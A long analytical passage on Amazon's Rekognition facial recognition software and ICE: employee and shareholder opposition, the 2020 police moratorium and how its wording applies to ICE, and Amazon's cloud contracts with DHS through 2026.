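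Guliani gave Congress a broader example from Pinellas County, in the same state, where the sheriff's office had used facial recognition since 2001. Prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that might help a defendant, but the county's public defender had reportedly never received information about facial recognition as part of those disclosures. Someone in deportation proceedings would have even less chance of finding out that it had been used, because the government does not have to provide a lawyer who could ask.

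Matt Cagle, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, told Frontline that Amazon was leaving ordinary people to work out whether the police were secretly monitoring them. Journalists and advocates could help, but Amazon had refused to give Congress a list of its police customers, and records requests are slow. When POGO sued ICE in 2019, Laperruque told the Washington Post that the public could not "afford to wait two years" to learn how agencies were using the technology, according to Security Today.

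Jassy's claim also depends on what Amazon counted as misuse. Amazon had defended Washington County for running searches without a minimum score, so a police department could evidently ignore the company's main advice on accuracy without adding to the number of reported misuses. The claim is therefore weak evidence that police were using Rekognition well, though it is not evidence that they were abusing it. Cagle's warning to Frontline was mainly about abuse he could foresee.

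### The second employee letter, and employees who disagreed

In July 2019, after reports of poor conditions in immigration detention and threats of new deportation raids, employees recirculated the 2018 petition with a new letter, this time focusing on Palantir. BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Said The Government Should Decide Whether It Can Sell Tech* includes the full text.

The employees based their argument on AWS's acceptable use policy, which allowed it to suspend customers for activities that "violate the rights of others" or might harm Amazon's reputation. They argued that Palantir did both by helping ICE deport people, and cited a 2016 court disclosure that ERO, ICE's deportation branch, used Palantir's systems to gather information for its cases. They also pointed out that AWS had removed WikiLeaks, which published leaked documents, on the grounds that it might endanger innocent people.

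The WikiLeaks precedent was their best point because it showed that AWS could judge a customer's conduct without waiting for new legislation. The letter was weaker on detention conditions because its most shocking examples, such as 900 people in a space meant for 125, came from Border Patrol facilities, which ICE does not run.

Amazon responded to this letter with its July statement on AI regulation, which did not really address the main demand. Palantir was running its software on AWS, and even the strictest law on facial recognition would not have changed that.

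Other employees opposed the letter, whose signers had called themselves "Amazonians." Some said they would not object to selling technology to law enforcement in general, and others supported ICE's mission of enforcing immigration law. A source at the company told BuzzFeed News that the debate became heated. It is unclear how the rest of the staff divided.

Bezos treated the matter as one for senior leaders, not employees, to decide. He spoke at a defense forum in California in December 2019, while Amazon was contesting the Pentagon's award of a large cloud contract to Microsoft. Defense One's *Amazon's Bezos Hits Silicon Valley For Not Working With Pentagon* (2019) reported him saying that staff who opposed military work were entitled to their opinions, "but it is the job of a senior leadership team ..."

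## Shareholder votes, the police moratorium and Amazon's immigration contracts, 2018 to 2026

Some of Amazon's investors objected to Rekognition before its employees did. On June 18, 2018, three days after the AWS salesperson's follow-up email to HSI, the ACLU of Washington delivered a letter in which shareholders asked Bezos to stop providing the software to governments. They argued that the technology might not only threaten customers' privacy but also "raise substantial risks for our Company" and lower its stock price, according to the press release attached to the ACLU's *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018).

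That argument could appeal to an investor with no opinion on police surveillance, but it gave Amazon no reason to stop the sales if they made money and the controversy passed.

### The votes of May 2019

Shareholders voted on two proposals about facial recognition at Amazon's annual meeting on May 22, 2019. The first would have stopped Amazon from selling the technology to government agencies without the board's approval. The second asked the board to commission an independent study of whether Rekognition threatened privacy and civil rights or unfairly targeted people of color, immigrants and activists. The board opposed both proposals. Shareholder votes like these are usually not binding on a company's board.

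The proposal to restrict sales won 2.4 percent of the vote, or about 8.3 million shares, and the proposal for a study won 27.5 percent, or about 94.2 million shares, according to Dastin (2019), in *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*. Many investors evidently wanted to know more about the risks, but hardly any were ready to limit sales.

Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal* gives a higher figure for the study. Open MIC, which organized the proposal, left out Bezos, who controlled 16 percent of Amazon's stock. The full counts published by GeekWire make it possible to check the result. There were 94.2 million votes for the study, 239.6 million against and 8.2 million abstentions. Bezos's 16 percent came to about 79 million shares. If he voted all of them against the study, as the board recommended, the calculation is:

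94.2 ÷ (94.2 + 239.6 − 79) ≈ 37 percent

This figure excludes abstentions, which Amazon counts as votes against. Including them lowers it to about 36 percent. Even without Bezos's shares, the proposal for a study would have failed by either count, and the proposal to restrict sales would have received only about 3 percent.

Open MIC called the result a "major red flag" for the board. It was high for Amazon, where outside proposals had often won less than 5 percent in earlier years. But six other proposals at the same meeting also won more than 25 percent, including requests for reports on food waste and hate speech. Some of the support for the study may have come from investors who wanted more disclosure from Amazon in general.

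Support for the study grew over the next two years, according to *Rekognition*, an entry in the shareholder proposal database of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI).

| Annual meeting | Votes for the Rekognition study |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 27.5% |
| 2020 | 31.9% |
| 2021 | 34.3% |

In their 2021 proposal, the investors argued that selling Rekognition to governments hurt morale inside Amazon, and they mentioned the protests that followed the reported pitch to ICE. They also wanted the proposed study to examine whether Amazon might sell the software to repressive governments.

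### The police moratorium

Amazon had already suspended police use of Rekognition by the 2021 vote. On June 10, 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, it published a statement titled *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The company hoped the year would give Congress enough time to write rules for facial recognition. Organizations that used the software to help trafficking victims and find missing children could keep using it.

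Amazon didn't explain the timing of its decision, according to AP's *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition* (2020). IBM had announced that week that it was withdrawing from facial recognition. Clare Garvie, a Georgetown University researcher who had studied public records on the subject, called Amazon's decision "an important symbolic step" but did not expect it to change much. She had found only two US agencies using or testing Rekognition. The Orlando police had already decided not to adopt it, and the Washington County sheriff's office suspended its use after Amazon's announcement.

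In May 2021, Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice, according to *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021), a Reuters report. PRI recorded investors' reasons for backing a later version of the proposal. One of them, the asset manager Anima Sgr, took the extension as a sign that Amazon recognized the risks, but complained that the company had not explained what it would do if Congress never passed a law.

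### Did the moratorium cover ICE?

Amazon's announcement referred only to "police use." AP asked whether that included federal law enforcement agencies and got no answer. A member of Congress who welcomed the moratorium also asked about federal agencies such as DHS and ICE, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. Congress member welcomes AWS's facial recognition moratorium, demands further explanations*.

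The May 2026 version of AWS's service terms applies the moratorium to the use of Rekognition's face comparison feature "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations." The moratorium does not apply to searches for missing persons.

On an ordinary reading, that wording leaves ICE out. ERO, the deportation branch, falls outside both parts of it because ERO is not a police department and deportation is mostly a civil matter. HSI conducts criminal investigations, but it is a federal agency that few people would call a police department. Amazon could read its own phrase more broadly, and it doesn't appear to have ever said outright that ICE was exempt.

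Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's terms from soon after the announcement. The terms did not mention the moratorium on June 24, 2020, and copies from June 26 onward limited it to criminal investigations. Anyone who had read only the announcement could reasonably have expected a wider ban.

In 2024, after the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had a project involving Rekognition, Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium extended to federal agencies like the FBI. A spokesperson repeated that it concerned "police departments" and said it was false to suggest that Amazon had relaxed it. This did not answer the question directly, but if Amazon had barred the FBI, it could easily have said so.

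AWS also has rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. Agencies must publicly describe how they use facial recognition. Agencies can't use Rekognition for sustained surveillance of a particular person without an independent review, such as a court order, except in an emergency involving a threat of death or serious harm.

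These rules would probably apply to HSI but would be much less likely to apply to ERO. They cover only criminal investigations, and AWS defines a law enforcement agency as one whose "primary purpose and responsibilities" are criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. An ICE officer looking for someone to deport could therefore face fewer specific restrictions under Amazon's terms than an agent investigating a smuggler. AWS's general acceptable use policy would still apply to both.

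### Whether ICE ever used Rekognition

ICE said in 2018 that it had no contract with Amazon for the services in question, but that statement did not cover later years, and Amazon has not said whether it has had one since. At a New York City Council hearing in early 2019, the council's speaker, Corey Johnson, asked Amazon's vice president for public policy, Brian Huseman, about the company's relationship with ICE. Johnson had not mentioned Rekognition, but Huseman replied that Amazon provided it "to a variety of government agencies" and thought the federal government should have access. Afterward, a spokesperson would not deny that Amazon worked with ICE, citing a policy of not discussing clients, according to BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Won't Say It Doesn't Work With ICE*.

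Huseman may have brought up Rekognition only because POGO's article had appeared three months earlier. His answer shows that Amazon was willing to supply the software to ICE, which the emails had already made clear, but not that it had done so.

The FBI project shows what a federal agency might do with Rekognition. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the department's inventory of AI systems listed the project as in its "initiation" phase. The FBI planned to customize Rekognition to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images and videos it had lawfully acquired. This is close to the video tagging and "custom object libraries" that Amazon offered HSI in its June 2018 email, and it makes an innocent reading of that email somewhat more plausible. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would clarify whether the FBI was also using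 the software on faces.

It is unclear whether ICE has bought or used Rekognition since 2018. A contract for AWS services would not be enough to show that it had, because Rekognition is one of many products available through an AWS account. An agency could spend heavily on AWS without running face searches, or run them under a contract that mentions only cloud services.

### The face recognition ICE does use

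ICE did get a face recognition tool for use on the street. In 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points an ICE phone's camera at someone, and the app tries to identify them from their face or fingerprints. The face search uses a system belonging to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, which ordinarily uses it to photograph people entering or leaving the country.

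CBP has been photographing travelers for years, so its system already had a gallery of photos to match faces against, which ICE would have had to find for Rekognition. The app, Mobile Fortify, also makes the 2018 question of whether HSI's tools would spread to ERO, ICE's deportation branch, largely moot, since ICE described it in an email to all ERO personnel.

Nathan Freed Wessler, a deputy project director at the ACLU, told 404 Media that using such unreliable technology to identify people on the street was "a recipe for disaster." He added that Congress had never authorized DHS to use face recognition for this. His first objection resembles the ACLU's criticism of Rekognition, but Amazon's rules on thresholds and human review would not help with Mobile Fortify, because they bind only Amazon's customers. The moratorium the ACLU wanted from Congress could have prevented Mobile Fortify, but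 a refusal by Amazon to sell Rekognition to ICE would not have.

### Amazon's cloud business with ICE and DHS

Amazon's known business with ICE is in cloud computing. Mother Jones' *Amazon Powers ICE. Its Workers Aren't Happy* (2026) cites Forbes reporting that ICE has spent at least $25 million on Amazon Web Services (AWS) during the second Trump administration. That is a small sum for AWS, which is more profitable than all of Amazon's retail operations.

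But it probably understates how much ICE relies on Amazon. AWS also has contracts with Palantir, whose software still supports much of ICE's deportation work. When ICE pays Palantir and Palantir pays AWS, the second payment doesn't count as ICE spending on Amazon.

In 2026, DHS chose AWS for a much larger contract, worth up to $2.56 billion, under Cumulus, a program to centralize the department's purchases of cloud services. GovConWire's *AWS Lands Potential $2.6B DHS Cumulus Cloud Acquisition Contract* (2026) describes a one-year contract that DHS can extend four times and use to order services as needed. If DHS spent the full amount, it would average about $510 million a year. The contract covers the whole department, including agencies with no role in deportation, and DHS also planned awards to other large cloud providers.

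Hosting and face recognition involve Amazon in different ways, though critics have sometimes treated them as the same thing. With Rekognition, Amazon's own software would match faces. With hosting, Amazon might store the photographs while another company's software compared them, or it might store payroll records. Hosting is harder to replace, since moving an agency's databases to another provider takes far more work than switching off one tool. As a host, Amazon is less directly responsible for any particular error, but it may support many more of ICE's operations.

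The Cumulus contract covers almost every kind of commercially available cloud software, and Rekognition is such a product. Unless DHS decided otherwise, ICE could probably order it through Cumulus without a separate contract naming it. An answer based on public procurement data, like the one ICE gave in 2018, would then be even less informative.

### The opposition of 2026

Opponents inside and outside Amazon now concentrated on its cloud business. On February 13, 2026, protesters outside Amazon's Seattle headquarters demanded that it stop serving ICE and CBP, and dumped ice on the grass. Common Dreams put the crowd at 200 to 250 people. NationofChange's *Seattle protesters confront Amazon over ICE contracts and surveillance ties* (2026) described the protest as part of wider unrest over government contracts at technology companies. Google employees had circulated an open letter urging their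 company to disclose and end its dealings with ICE and CBP. FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Amazon workers rally to cut company ties with ICE* reported that Amazon workers and local groups who rallied outside the company's Spheres in Seattle also wanted it to end its partnership with Palantir. Employees had made the same demand in 2018.

The coalition had changed more than the demands. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Amazon leadership*, tech workers and Teamsters members jointly petitioned the company to "Get ICE out of our work." They wrote that AWS had recently earned $64 million in contracts with ICE and CBP. This is consistent with the Forbes figure, which covers ICE alone and counts money already spent. They also wrote that many of them were immigrants, which gave them a personal reason to object. Mother Jones reported in May that non-union tech workers had joined unionized warehouse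 workers at another rally.

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Shareholder Resolution Targets AI Work With Israel, DHS* (2025) reported that a religious investor, the American Baptist Home Mission Societies, had filed a proposal for Amazon's 2026 annual meeting. The proposal asked the board to report on whether the company's sales of AI and cloud services matched its principles for responsible AI.

The full text is in PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*. The investor wrote that AWS hosted many DHS systems for tracking and deporting immigrants and would host a new biometric database, Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology. If so, Amazon would be closely involved in the government's face recognition even if nobody at DHS used Rekognition. But the investor relied partly on advocacy groups' reports from 2018 and 2023, so its account may not describe the systems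 as they stood in 2026.

Shareholders did not get to vote on the proposal. In a January 2026 letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Amazon's lawyer argued that it covered substantially the same subject as earlier ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026). The most recent of those, in 2024, had won 16.8 percent of the vote. SEC Rule 14a-8(i)(12) lets a company exclude a repeated proposal if its latest vote was below 5 percent after one vote, 15 percent after two, or 25 percent after three or more within five years. Since 16.8 percent was not enough, Amazon must have been applying the 25 percent threshold. The proposal for a Rekognition study had exceeded that threshold in 2021.

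The SEC told Amazon on January 30 that it would not object. This was a weak endorsement, because the agency had largely stopped judging such disputes and was sending these letters to companies on request. The SEC also agreed not to object when Amazon excluded a proposal for a report on the effects of US immigration policy.

In the proposal on DHS and Israel, the investor cited a 2025 investigation and wrote that Amazon's cloud contract with Israel barred AWS from suspending the country's access even if it broke the terms of service. If that is right, Amazon had agreed not to use against Israel the penalty that Jassy offered as the main safeguard when he defended those terms in 2018.

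In November 2026, the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers to use Rekognition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. AWS replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers ran in its cloud, but the Guardian also reported that the military had notified Amazon of the upload. Lack of visibility would make it hard for Amazon to enforce its terms, but not in this case if Amazon knew about the use.

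Workers responded with an internal petition and a public one, calling on Amazon to investigate and to stop selling facial recognition technology to Israel (Saunders, 2026, *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*).
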